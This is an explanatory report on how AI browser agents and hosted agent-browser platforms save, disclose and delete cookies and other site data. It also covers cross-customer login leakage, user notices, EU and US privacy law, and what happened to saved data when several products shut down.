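A Context includes cookies, localStorage, IndexedDB, autofill entries and website permissions. It leaves out sessionStorage and the browser's ordinary cache of images, fonts and scripts. It does keep service workers (scripts a website installs in the browser so that it can work offline) and the files they have stored, so a website can still access some of its saved files on the next visit.

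Browserbase also backs up cookies that have no expiry date. A browser normally deletes these when it closes, and some websites rely on that to end a login. An agent using a Context could still be signed in a week later, unless the website's server has ended the session.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added saved profiles to its remote browser for agents in February 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) gives speed as the main reason. For business customers that run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day, a saved login cuts each session's setup time from minutes to tens of seconds.

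AWS saves a profile only when the developer's software requests it, and the software should make that request before the session ends. AWS's *Using browser profiles* warns that each save replaces the previous contents. If two sessions load the same profile and both save it, the later save therefore erases whatever the earlier one added.

Browser Use, the company behind the open-source tool of the same name, also rents out remote browsers. Its hosted profiles keep cookies, localStorage and logins, and developers can copy in a login from a browser on their own computer. Browser Use stores the conversation with the agent, the agent's files and the browser profile under three separate IDs, so a developer who deletes one may leave the other two. The remote browser can stay open after a run ends, in case the user gives more instructions.

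H Company, a French AI company, lets developers load a profile by its ID, but sessions that do so discard their changes unless the developer turns on saving. H Company also gives each developer a default profile, and sessions that use it save their state automatically. If several of these sessions run at once, only one can save.

The table compares the six platforms. "Not stated" means that the company's guide to profiles does not cover the point.

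| Platform | What happens by default | How to keep new state | Encrypted in storage | Expiry of the profile | How the developer deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP | Keeps the profile | Automatic | Not stated | Not stated | Delete the folder |
| Stagehand, local browser | Deletes a temporary profile at shutdown | Choose a folder | Not stated | Not stated | Delete the folder |
| Browserbase Contexts | Starts empty and saves nothing | Load a Context and turn on saving | Yes | None | Through the API or dashboard |
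| AWS AgentCore | Saves nothing | Request a save during the session | Not stated | Not stated | Through the API |
| Browser Use, hosted | Not stated | Save a profile and load it by ID | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| H Company | Discards changes, except in default profiles | Turn on saving | Not stated | None | Through the API |

An API is the interface through which a developer's software sends commands to the platform.

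Encrypting a stored profile protects it from someone who obtains the files, but not from a person or program with permission to load it, because the platform has to decrypt the profile before the browser can use it.

Moving a profile between computers can also weaken its encryption. Chrome often encrypts cookies with a key stored only on the computer where they were saved, so a remote server can't decrypt them. H Company therefore has developers create the profile with a key built into the browser, which its servers can also use. Anyone who obtained the profile archive could presumably decrypt the cookies too, and H Company tells developers to treat it as a secret. It also warns them not to upload their everyday Chrome folder, which contains all their passwords, session tokens and browsing history.

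Browserbase says developers can reuse a Context for weeks or months. The logins inside may expire sooner, but data in localStorage has no expiry date. If a developer abandons a project without deleting the Context, a customer's identifiers could stay in storage indefinitely.

### Who holds the delete button

The deletion controls in the table are for the platform's account holder. Browserbase's *Search, Fetch, and better WebMCP support in Stagehand 4.1* (2026) reports that since 19 August 2026, customers have been able to view and delete Contexts in a dashboard and see which sessions were created with each one. Before that, they had to use the API.

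The end user may have no direct control over a saved profile. Suppose a bookkeeper signs in to a supplier's website through a developer's app. The login cookie goes into a profile under the developer's account, where the bookkeeper can't see it. The bookkeeper can get it deleted only if the developer has added a button for this or acts on a request. None of the six platforms tells developers in its guide to profiles to add such a button.

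Even a developer who is willing to delete the bookkeeper's data could miss a copy. Browserbase explains how to combine the cookies from two Contexts in a third without changing the originals. If the app has done this, the bookkeeper's login cookie remains in the combined Context after the original is deleted.

Browserbase notes that a saved login may stop working if the user changes their password or signs out of all devices on the website, so the bookkeeper has some control over it. Doing either could lock the agent out of the account, but the other cookies and site data would remain in the profile.

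The platforms' privacy terms also give developers much of the responsibility for end users' data:

- Kernel, another company that rents out browsers for agents, calls the developer the "data controller" for end users' information. In European data protection law, this is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and it has to answer people's requests about that data.
- Browser Use's *Privacy Policy* does not cover information that the company processes for its customers. The company's agreements with those customers apply instead.
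- Browserbase's *Privacy Policy* (2024) does not mention Contexts. It does cover recordings of browser sessions, which Browserbase keeps for 30 days, and it leaves developers to give any necessary notices and obtain consent.

A platform may have a record of a developer's 500 profiles but not of whose they are, so requests to delete data go through the developer. The end user has to know which app to ask, and the developer has to know which profile belongs to that person. If one profile holds several people's data, the developer may be unable to delete one person's data without signing the others out.

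### What is known about Director

Director shows how unclear this can be even when one company makes both the tool and the platform. Browserbase launched it in June 2025 to let people automate web tasks without writing code, according to the company's *Introducing Director* (2025). Director turns a user's plain-English description of a task into a working agent. In the 2025 tests, it kept profile state without telling users or letting them delete it.

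Browserbase could have used Contexts to store Director's saved state, but it has not said whether it did. Its setup guide for using Director with 1Password mentions Contexts only as a further feature to explore. According to the same guide, users sign in to Director with a Browserbase account, so they might be able to find and delete the saved state in the new dashboard if it is in a Context. The dashboard probably won't help if Browserbase stores the state some other way.

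Director's 1Password connection protects passwords but may not control saved logins. As with Claude in Chrome, 1Password fills in a password only after the user approves the request, but the website then sets a session cookie. If Director keeps that cookie, a later task could open the account without the user approving again.

It is also unclear whether Director is still available. In May 2026, Browserbase's website menu still listed it on the Director product page, *Describe it. Watch it happen*. In July, 1Password's documentation still referred people to Director to try the password feature. A version of the menu from 21 September or later no longer lists Director.

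Browserbase's published updates from mid-March to 21 September do not mention Director. They include the 30 June launch of Browserbase Agents, which, like Director, carries out web tasks from plain-language instructions, but is for developers. Browserbase has probably stopped promoting Director, but the updates don't show whether existing users can still open it or what happened to any profiles it saved.

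### How one customer could receive another's login

If customers share a profile, an agent working for one customer could open a website logged in as someone else, because a login cookie gives access to an account. This can be a more immediate problem than tracking.

tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, a blog post for software developers, explains how this could happen by accident. Starting a clean copy of Chromium can take about eight seconds, so some developers keep a group of browsers running and give each new request to whichever is free. If the software doesn't clear a browser properly between customers, the next customer's agent inherits the previous one's logins.

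Suppose an agent collects an invoice for one bookkeeper, and the app then reuses the same browser for another bookkeeper. The second bookkeeper's agent opens the same supplier's website, which reads the first bookkeeper's cookie and shows that person's invoices. Neither the website nor the agent has malfunctioned, and the app's logs record a page that loaded normally, so the mistake might go unnoticed until the second bookkeeper sees the wrong invoices.

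Clearing the cookies may not be enough. The post lists other places where data can remain, including IndexedDB, cached files, browser extensions, downloads and saved form entries, and says most homemade clearing routines miss some of them. Files saved by a service worker are especially easy to overlook, and the browser could use them to show one customer's private page to the next customer without contacting the website.

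Sharing a profile also makes websites' records less accurate. An advertising company would see one returning browser and could combine several people's visits into one history. If two customers sign in to different accounts on the same website, the website could wrongly link both accounts to one person.

There appear to be no well-documented cases of an agent platform giving one customer another's login in this way, and the blog post names none. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the fault is hard to spot in logs and companies may not publicise it.

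The closest published warning is about a leak between websites rather than between customers. In July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed a critical flaw in Lightpanda, a browser designed for AI and automation. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52843* (2026), Lightpanda attached login cookies to requests even when a page's instructions should have excluded them. A malicious website could therefore send requests to another website as the signed-in user. Lightpanda's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.9.

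### Published safeguards

Browser Use advises developers to "use one profile per end user". This keeps customers' logins separate and makes it possible to delete one person's data, but websites can still link all of that person's tasks.

Browserbase recommends a separate Context for each website and login, mainly because large Contexts can slow a session down. Separate Contexts would also prevent an advertising company with content on two suppliers' websites from linking the visits by cookie.

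For tasks that don't need a saved login, a temporary profile avoids most of these problems. Playwright can avoid an eight-second wait by quickly creating a separate, empty session inside a browser that is already running. The developer's software still has to create a new session for each request and close it afterwards. Playwright's *Configuration* also describes an optional setting that lets several connected programs share one session. This could be useful when all the programs work for the same person, but it is a poor choice for an app with many customers.

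Stagehand tells developers to protect a profile's folder or Context ID like a password, keep it out of version control, and use it for only one automated job. Many developers might otherwise treat an ID as a harmless label and copy it into logs or support messages.

AWS lets a business control which employees and programs can create, load, save or delete profiles. H Company is less restrictive and lets any agent in an organisation load any of that organisation's profiles. If an app's own software has permission to load every profile, neither system can identify which of the app's customers made a request. The developer still has to check that each profile belongs to the person the agent is working for.

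## What users are told about saved state

People whose logins are stored on a developer platform may never learn that a saved profile exists. The makers of consumer AI tools publish explanations, but who sees them depends largely on where they appear. Everyone who signs in sees a message shown while the browser saves the login, whereas a help page mainly reaches people who already suspect there is something to look up.

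### Where the notices appear

Anthropic comes closest to explaining saved state as it happens. According to its help page, the first time Claude's built-in browser opens, it offers to let the user "Stay signed in to your sites" by importing cookies. This offer describes the result plainly but covers only the import. A separate note on the help page explains that the browser also keeps logins the user adds later.

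OpenAI and Google rely more on settings and help pages. Both companies' help pages describe prompts during a task, such as requests to approve a website or confirm a purchase, but they don't mention any message shown when the browser saves a login cookie. A user could answer every prompt without learning that later tasks will start signed in. Google explains the saved cookies under a heading about deleting data, so users who don't already know the data exists may not look there.

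The privacy notices differ more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists remote browser cookies among the data the company collects. The equivalent list in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) mentions the Atlas browser, which has since closed, but not the cloud browser. That version dates from May, three months before the cloud browser could sign in to websites.

Perplexity put its notice on Comet's start page, in a panel called Privacy Snapshot. Digital Watch Observatory's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* describes the panel as a place where people can review and change their privacy settings. The panel is hard to miss, but the controls described in TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* cover browsing history, open tabs and website permissions, not the cookies Comet keeps between tasks.

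| Place | Tool | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opening | Claude's built-in browser | "Stay signed in to your sites" | Anthropic |
| Settings | ChatGPT cloud browser | "Cookies", under "Browser data" | OpenAI |
| Start page | Comet | "Privacy Snapshot" | Digital Watch Observatory |
| Help page | ChatGPT cloud browser | "will persist for future tasks until it expires" | OpenAI |
| Help page | Gemini Spark, remote browser | "saved for future sessions for your convenience" | Google |
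| Privacy notice | Gemini Spark, remote browser | "cookies that contain your website authentication info" | Google |
| Administrators' guide | Claude's built-in browser | "cookies and site data" | Anthropic |

Browser extensions also come with a notice before installation. Chrome Web Store's *Claude* lists "Web history" and "Website content" among the data that Anthropic's extension handles, but not cookies. The extension asks for a "storage" permission, which Anthropic says saves the user's preferences. This permission is unrelated to the cookies that websites leave during a task, though a user could easily assume otherwise.

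Guides for developers and administrators reach the fewest end users. Browserbase documents what its saved profiles contain, but a bookkeeper using an app that another company built on Browserbase has no reason to read that. Similarly, Anthropic warns Enterprise customers that their users get no automatic notice when an administrator turns on the built-in browser, and suggests that the organisation tell them.

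Mozilla's Smart Window is a better example, although it covers the assistant's memories rather than cookies. With each answer, it shows the user which memories were included in the request and lets them rerun the request without those memories. A browser agent could similarly tell the user that it had opened the clinic's website with a login saved in March.

### What the notices leave out

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all state clearly that a later task can reuse a login. OpenAI's wording is slightly inconsistent. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that OpenAI's help page first says that a login "will persist" and later only that it "may remain active".

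The companies are much less specific about the kinds of data they keep. Google's help page refers to "browser data such as cookies", and OpenAI's to cookies, browser data and signed-in sessions. Neither mentions localStorage, IndexedDB or the cache. Anthropic's guide for administrators uses the phrase "site data", which probably includes localStorage and IndexedDB, since browsers often use it that way, but its page for ordinary users refers to cookies and logins.

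Ordinary browsers use broad terms too. Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* lists browsing history, form data, "temporary internet files, and cookies", which at least covers the cache. An incomplete list matters more in a remote browser because the user can't open the profile folder to see what else is there.

Companies often state how long they keep conversations, but not how long they keep cookies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the cloud browser's predecessor, says the company removes deleted chats and their screenshots within 90 days. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and Perplexity deletes queries it classifies as personal after 30 days. Users could wrongly apply one of these figures to the agent's cookies, which may last for less time or much longer.

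It is also hard to tell who can see the saved data. OpenAI's page on the old agent explains when staff and contractors may look at a user's content, including screenshots, but doesn't mention cookies there. Google says that human reviewers see some of the data it collects, and its list of that data includes login cookies. Although a literal reading would let reviewers see those cookies, Google probably doesn't mean that people inspect them, because its detailed account of the process describes reviews of chats.

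All three companies present saved cookies as a way to avoid signing in again. The most important fact they omit is that a shop or an advertising company can use the same cookies to recognise the agent a month later, even if the user never signed in.

Descriptions of a tool also go out of date. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* correctly described the original defaults for importing cookies, but a reader who relied on it after Anthropic changed those defaults could have accidentally copied a bank login.

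### Whether people notice and understand

Ukani and colleagues singled out Director for not disclosing its saved profile. They counted documentation and the introductions shown to new users as disclosure, and did not ask any users what they knew. Their result therefore shows that the other tools made the information available, but not that people had read it.

OpenAI's page for the old agent explains that cookies persist "for convenience, just like a regular browser". The explanation is accurate and easy to read, but it only helps users who find the page and know what a regular browser keeps.

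Few people read notices that they can skip. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a fictional social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy entirely, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

In *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (2015), Balebako, Schaub and colleagues had people try a quiz app and later tested their memory of its privacy notice. People who saw the notice while using the app remembered more than those who saw it in the app store. This suggests that an extension's store listing is a poor place for the only warning about saved state.

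People can misunderstand private browsing even when they have just read an explanation of it. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations. Twelve came from desktop and mobile browsers, and the other was a deliberately vague control. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested. For example, 56.3% of participants thought that Google would not save searches made in private mode while signed in to a Google account.

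In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, Abu-Salma and Livshits (2020) used interviews and design sessions to find out why people misunderstand private browsing. Most participants had the wrong idea of how it works. The word "private" suggested much more than the mode's main purpose, which is to hide browsing from other people who use the same device. None of the three browser explanations studied made that purpose clear.

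Each AI task starts with an empty conversation, which could mislead people in a similar way even without the word. Neither of these private browsing studies tested that.

Deletion controls cause similar confusion. *"If I press delete, it's gone"* (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 22 people about deleting data from online services. Some considered only what disappeared from the screen, while others also thought about copies on the company's servers. A user who considers only the screen could delete a conversation with an agent and reasonably believe that the saved logins had gone too.

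Habib, Pearman and colleagues watched 24 people look for privacy choices, including data deletion, on nine websites (*"It's a scavenger hunt"*, 2020). Participants found choices in account settings easier to use than those in privacy policies, but many still needed a help page or wrote to the company. The comparison supports OpenAI's and Google's decision to put their deletion controls in settings.

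Research on people who use AI agents is newer and mostly concerns other kinds of data. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people about chatbots that remember earlier conversations. Many only partly understood how this memory worked. Browser cookies are probably harder to understand, because a chatbot may mention something it remembers, while a website can read a cookie without any visible sign.

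Supervising an agent doesn't necessarily make up for a poor notice. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, had 300 people compare their own replies to messages with replies written by an agent. Because many people preferred the agent's reply or considered both acceptable, harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% to 55%. This happened even though participants could read every word before choosing, while a person watching an agent browse can't see what its profile is saving.

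### The case for short notices

Providers have good reasons to keep notices brief. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Few people know what IndexedDB is, and naming it in a login form could distract them from checking the website's address for signs of phishing.

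Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Ukani and colleagues cite research showing that most people obey browser warnings about dangerous websites, but those warnings are rare and the response to them is obvious. A browser may save dozens of cookies while loading one page. If an agent announced each one, users would soon dismiss the messages without reading them, and might dismiss a request to approve a payment the same way.

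These are good arguments against long or constant notices, but they don't justify leaving out the main consequence. "Websites can recognise this browser in later tasks" is about as short as OpenAI's current sentence on logins, and avoids technical terms. A provider could show it once, when the user first signs in, and put the list of stores on a linked page.

### European rules on notice and consent

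The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to explain their use of personal data in a concise, clear and easily accessible way. When a company collects data directly from someone, it must tell them at that time why it wants the data, who will receive it, and how long it will keep it. If it can't give a period, it must explain how it decides how long to keep the data.

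"Until it expires" arguably meets the last requirement for a login cookie, because the website sets the expiry date. A vaguer promise might not, because the EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that it is not enough for a company to say it keeps data as long as its legitimate purposes require. In its US policy, OpenAI promises to keep data "for only as long as we need" and gives some more specific periods, but people in Europe have a separate policy.

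The same authorities recommend layered notices, with the most important facts first and the details a click away. Providers can therefore keep their opening notice short without breaking the law, as long as it doesn't hide anything that would surprise the user.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who stores or reads information on a user's device to inform the user clearly and get consent, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. It covers localStorage, IndexedDB and cached identifiers as well as cookies. Login cookies usually qualify for the exception, but advertising cookies don't.

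In its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies, and that websites must tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them. The ruling on pre-ticked boxes makes Anthropic's preselected import list look questionable, but the comparison isn't exact because the user has to click a button and confirm the import. Anthropic could also argue that copying the cookies is necessary for something the user has requested.

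The directive clearly applies to a browser on the user's own computer. Anthropic describes its built-in browser as "Claude's browser, not yours", but the files are on the user's device, and the law doesn't depend on whose browser it is.

Remote browsers are harder to classify because the directive protects a user's "terminal equipment". The EU's data protection authorities have said that people can own this equipment, rent it or receive it in some other way. A remote browser that keeps one person's logins is like a rented computer, which supports applying the rule. But the machine is in the provider's data centre and may serve many customers, while the user's phone or laptop only displays the results. Whether the rule applies appears to be unsettled.

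Cookies attached to someone's account are personal data, so the GDPR requires the provider to explain what it keeps. That applies even if a court decides that websites don't need consent under the ePrivacy rule to store cookies in a remote browser. Google doesn't currently offer Gemini Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so the issue doesn't arise for that product there.

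It is also uncertain whether an agent can consent for its user by clicking "accept all" on a cookie banner. Under the GDPR, consent must be an informed choice by the person concerned. A user who asked an agent to find the cheapest running shoes, for example, may not have made that choice.

### US deception law and the Incognito case

No general US federal law requires every company to explain how it stores personal data, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decisions.

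Two older cases show how this could apply to browser agents:

- In 2009 the retailer Sears settled FTC charges over software that tracked customers' browsing, including some of their activity on secure websites. Sears had disclosed the full extent of the tracking, but only in a long licence agreement, and the FTC considered that inadequate.
- In 2011 the advertising company ScanScout settled charges over a privacy policy that told people they could avoid its cookies through their browser settings. It was using Flash cookies, which those settings didn't block.

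The ScanScout case is a warning to any provider with a button labelled "Cookies". The label could be deceptive if the button left identifiers in localStorage while the company implied that everything had been removed, though the argument for deception would be weaker if the label were only vague.

Some states go further. When larger businesses collect people's data, California requires them to disclose how long they intend to keep each category or how they will set that period.

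The best-known dispute about a browser's privacy notice is *Brown v. Google*, a class action filed in California in 2020. The plaintiffs said Google had collected data about their private browsing through the advertising and measurement tools it provides to other websites. Google argued that users had consented, partly because Chrome's Incognito screen warned that websites might still see their activity.

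In August 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis. Google had never explicitly told users that it would collect this data itself, so she could not rule that they had agreed to it. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. Under terms filed in April 2024, it agreed to delete or anonymise billions of records, rewrite its disclosures, and keep blocking third-party cookies in Incognito by default for five years. The class received no damages, but individuals remained free to sue. Google also changed the Incognito screen to explain that websites and the services they use, "including Google", can still collect data.

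A federal appeals court set out a test for such notices later that year in *Calhoun v. Google*, a separate case about Chrome users who had not turned on syncing. It ruled that the lower court should have asked whether a reasonable person reading Google's disclosures would think they were agreeing to the data collection. A company that relies on consent therefore needs more than a relevant sentence somewhere in its documents.

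The makers of browser agents are in a stronger position than Google was in one respect, because they tell users that cookies and logins persist and generally don't promise that each task will be private. A claim like the one in *Brown* would be more plausible if a provider advertised a fresh browser for every task but reused old cookies.

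## Deleting the saved profile

Erasing a saved profile in an ordinary browser takes a few clicks, but the browser sorts the data into categories, and a website may still be able to recognise a user who misses one. AI tools with their own profiles often offer fewer choices, and their help pages don't always explain what a button removes.

### What each category in Chrome removes

The table shows which part of Chrome's deletion menu covers each kind of state. It draws mainly on Google's *Delete browsing data in Chrome*.

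| Saved state | Category in Chrome | What else the category removes |
|---|---|---|
| Visited-link history | Browsing history | Address-bar predictions and shortcuts on the new-tab page |
| Cookies, localStorage and IndexedDB | Cookies and other site data | Licences for protected films and music |
| Image cache | Cached images and files | Saved text from pages |

Google's page doesn't mention link colours, but Chrome clears its record of visited links along with the browsing history.

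One category covers cookies, localStorage and IndexedDB, so deleting it prevents a script from restoring a cookie from a copy in one of the other two. The script might still find an identifier in a cached file, so anyone who wants to stop a website from recognising them should also select the cache. Passwords, form entries and website permissions have their own categories. They matter less for linking visits, although an agent that can use a saved password may be able to log straight back in.

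### Choosing a time range or a single website

On a computer, Chrome can delete data from the last hour, day, week or four weeks, or from all time, according to Google's *Delete, allow, and manage cookies in Chrome*. On Android, the default range is only 15 minutes. Users can easily choose too short a range. For example, if an agent books a clinic appointment on Monday and the user clears the last hour on Friday, the clinic's cookie is still there.

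A time range also can't separate the agent's visits from the user's. If a user read the news while the agent shopped for shoes in the same profile, clearing that period would delete both sets of cookies.

Chrome can also delete one website's data. The control is under Settings > Privacy and security > Third-party cookies > See all site data and permissions, though it also covers sites the user visits directly. A bookkeeper could use it to remove a shoe shop's cookies and stay signed in to the accounting software. But if the shop's page embeds an advertising company, that company's third-party cookie is stored under its own name, and few users would know which name to search for. Clearing every site's data is a more reliable way to stop that cookie from linking visits.

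Sync copies data such as history and passwords between a user's devices, so a deletion can affect more devices than the user expects. Google warns that using an Android device to delete data saved to a Google Account removes it from every device signed in to that account. But Chrome doesn't normally sync websites' cookies, so someone who clears cookies on a phone probably still has to clear them on a laptop.

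Google's *Clear cache & cookies* says that users who delete their Chrome data with sync turned on stay signed in to their Google Account, so that Chrome can delete the data on their other devices. Google can therefore still recognise the browser after the user has cleared everything else.

### When a website asks the browser to delete its data

A website can have the browser erase the site's stored data by sending an instruction called Clear-Site-Data with a page. The draft standard, W3C's *Clear Site Data* (2017), gives the example of a social network that sends the instruction when someone signs out.

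The website chooses which types of data to clear:

- "Cookies" covers every cookie on the site's registrable domain, including those that scripts can't delete.
- "Storage" covers localStorage, sessionStorage, IndexedDB and service workers, but only for the exact origin that sent the instruction.
- "Cache" covers saved files from that origin.

Another option reloads the site's open pages so that scripts can't write back an identifier still in memory. None of the options deletes the browsing history, so visited links keep their colour.

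The difference in scope can leave data behind. If the clinic handles logins and bookings on servers with different addresses, an instruction from the login server clears the cookies for both but leaves the booking server's localStorage in place. The website may need to send the instruction more than once to delete everything, as with Chrome's partitioned storage.

Browser support is also uneven. Mozilla's *Clear-Site-Data* dates general support across browsers to September 2023, but Can I use's *HTTP header*, a compatibility table for web developers, lists the cache option as only partly supported in Chrome and Edge. Firefox dropped that option in version 94 and restored it in version 138. Support may be uneven because, according to the draft standard, browsers usually organise the cache by address and time, so finding every file from one origin can mean searching the whole cache.

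Users can't rely on the instruction because the website decides whether and when to send it. A clinic has good reason to clear a patient's data at sign-out, but an advertising company has little incentive to erase the identifier it uses to recognise people. W3C advises users who want data deleted at a particular time to use the browser's own controls.

### Why deleting a login cookie is not logging out

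Deleting a login cookie removes the browser's copy of the session identifier, but the session usually stays open on the website's server. Mozilla's *Session management* says "it is the server state that matters". Logging out should end the session on the server, after which no copy of the cookie works.

If the deleted cookie was the only copy, the difference has little practical effect, because nobody can present the identifier again. But an attacker may have stolen a copy, a developer's platform may hold one in a snapshot, or the user may have imported the cookie from Chrome into Claude's built-in browser. In the last case, clearing Claude's browser would leave Chrome signed in, while logging out in either browser would probably end the session in both.

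Someone who wants to log out of a website and delete the saved profile should log out first. Once the cookie is deleted, the browser can't identify the session to be closed, so the user would have to sign in again and look for an option to sign out of all devices, which not every website offers.

A session that nobody closes should eventually end. Mozilla describes an idle timeout, which ends a session after a period of inactivity, and an absolute timeout, which ends it after a fixed period even if it is in use. An agent that visits every morning would keep resetting an idle timeout, so only an absolute one would make the user log in again. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's rules on digital identity, forbids websites to rely on a cookie's expiry date to enforce these timeouts, because the server must do so itself.

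Logging out can also fail to end access:

- Some websites only appear to log the user out. OWASP's *Testing for logout functionality (OTG SESS 006)*, a guide for security testers, describes a common mistake in which the website changes the browser's cookie but leaves the old session open on the server. Anyone who restores the old cookie is signed in again.
- Some websites put the session's details in a signed token that the browser keeps. The server accepts any valid token without looking up a record, so it has no record to close. According to Mozilla, websites usually deal with this by making these tokens expire quickly and issuing new ones from a central server, which can refuse once the user has logged out.
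- A user who signed in through another company, such as Google, has two sessions. NIST notes that they end independently. If the agent logs out of a shop but stays signed in to Google, a later task may be able to enter the shop again without a password.

A website may still recognise a browser after a successful logout. Baheux's *What makes for a good sign-out experience?*, Google's advice for web developers, recommends removing sensitive data from cookies, localStorage, IndexedDB and caches when someone signs out. It advises against clearing everything, because a returning user would have to answer the cookie banner again. An identifier that the developer doesn't consider sensitive could therefore remain. Deleting the site's data is a better way to prevent recognition on the next visit, though logging out is better for ending access to an account.

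### The controls in current AI tools

An AI tool with a separate browser profile needs its own deletion control, but a tool that works in the user's own Chrome does not, because the cookies are in Chrome's profile, where the user can delete them. The table compares several current tools. "Unclear" means that the answer could not be determined from the company's published instructions.

| Tool | Where to delete saved state | One site or all | Automatic expiry | What is left |
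|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data > Cookies | Either | Logins expire when the website decides | Chats; possibly localStorage, IndexedDB and cached files |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Settings in the desktop app | Unclear | Unclear | Chats; possibly cached files |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser | gemini.google.com > Settings and help > Gemini Spark settings > Delete remote browser data | All at once | Google may delete data early, on no stated schedule | Chats, tasks and files; everything in the user's own Chrome |
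| ChatGPT extension, Claude in Chrome, and Spark's local browser | Chrome > More > Delete browsing data | Either | Chrome's usual limits | Any category the user doesn't select; the provider's own records |
| stagewise | Settings > Browsing > Clear data | By type of data | Unclear | Chats and downloaded files |

ChatGPT's cloud browser has the more useful deletion option of the two remote browsers because it lets users delete one site's data and keep the rest. A bookkeeper can remove a shoe shop's data and stay logged in to the accounting software. In Gemini Spark, deleting the shop's cookie also deletes every other saved login, so a user whose overnight task needs those logins has a reason to delay.

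However, the cloud browser's label is ambiguous. OpenAI tells users to select "Cookies" to remove "saved cloud browser data", then describes clearing "data" for one site or all of them. The button could erase everything a site has stored, or only its cookies. Chromium permits either design. Google's reference for extension developers lists cookies, localStorage, IndexedDB, the cache and the history as separate types of data, and software can delete one without the others.

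If the button removes only cookies, the user would be signed out, but the shoe shop could still restore its old identifier from localStorage. OpenAI could settle this by stating on its help page whether the button also clears localStorage.

OpenAI's instructions for the ChatGPT desktop browser list cookies, logged-in status and browsing history, so they are clearer about link history but leave the same doubt about whether deletion covers the other stores. Google's phrase for Spark, "all saved browser data from past sessions", is broad enough to cover every store in the remote browser, though its only example is cookies.

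stagewise's *Clear data*, the documentation for a browser with a built-in AI agent, is more precise. It lists history, cookies, cached files, localStorage, IndexedDB and service workers separately, and the menu selects most types by default. The documentation also covers what clearing leaves behind, including chats with the agent and downloaded files.

### Turning Gemini Spark off

Turning Spark off also deletes its remote browser data, along with the files and data from code that Spark has run on a remote computer. It doesn't erase anything from the user's own Chrome. Google pauses Spark's scheduled tasks but keeps them, and they resume automatically if the user turns Spark back on. They would presumably stop at the first website that requires a login.

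Google says that users who downgrade or cancel the plan that includes Spark lose access to Spark, but that their "data is retained". It doesn't specify whether this includes the remote browser's cookies. It is safer to delete the remote browser data, or turn Spark off, before cancelling.

Google's automatic deletion doesn't replace either step, because a signed-out user can't tell whether Google deleted the data or the website ended the session.

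### What happened when three products closed

Three AI browsing tools that stored cookies shut down in 2026. When a tool shuts down, its settings page may disappear before the saved data does, which makes it harder for users to control that data.

Google shut down Project Mariner on 4 May. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which reproduces a PC Mag report, states that Google gave no warning. People learned of the closure from a new message on the product's landing page, which thanked users and said that "its technology voyaged to other Google products". Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) adds that Google had moved staff off the project in March.

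The quoted message doesn't mention saved cookies. Mariner's browser ran on Google's machines, so users had no profile folder they could delete. The March version of Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explained how to delete finished tasks and keep data out of model training, but described no control for cookies. Google may have documented one elsewhere. But without notice of the closure, even users who knew of such a control had no particular reason to use it in time.

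ChatGPT Atlas closed on 9 August with about 30 days' notice. Until then, its users had nearly the same deletion controls as Chrome users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes separate options for deleting web history, cookies and site data, and cached files, with time ranges from 15 minutes to all time.

In its closure notice for Atlas, OpenAI told users how to export their bookmarks and to keep copies of important pages, but not how to erase the profile. It said Atlas would offer cookie exports "where available", but warned that users couldn't import active sessions into another browser. Anyone who exported cookies created another copy of their logins, which deleting the Atlas profile would not remove.

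OpenAI is more direct about deletion in the notice it published after the closure, where it warns users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings deletes Atlas data such as cookies. Deleting ChatGPT conversations doesn't remove the data either. The warning is useful because many people would expect uninstalling a program to remove its files. Atlas ran on the user's Mac, so at least some of the profile was stored there and could remain after uninstalling, as Firefox's profile folder does.

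OpenAI's retirement notice for Atlas doesn't give the profile folder's location or explain how to delete it. It refers people with requests about Atlas data to OpenAI's Privacy Portal or support team. The notice has also replaced the page that explained Atlas's browsing settings, so the original instructions are now harder to find.

By September, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent opened with a notice that the agent was no longer available and directed people to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. The old instructions remained underneath, including the advice to sign out of websites and remove cookies in ChatGPT's data controls. Former users can't tell from the page whether that control still deletes the agent's cookies, or whether OpenAI has erased them.

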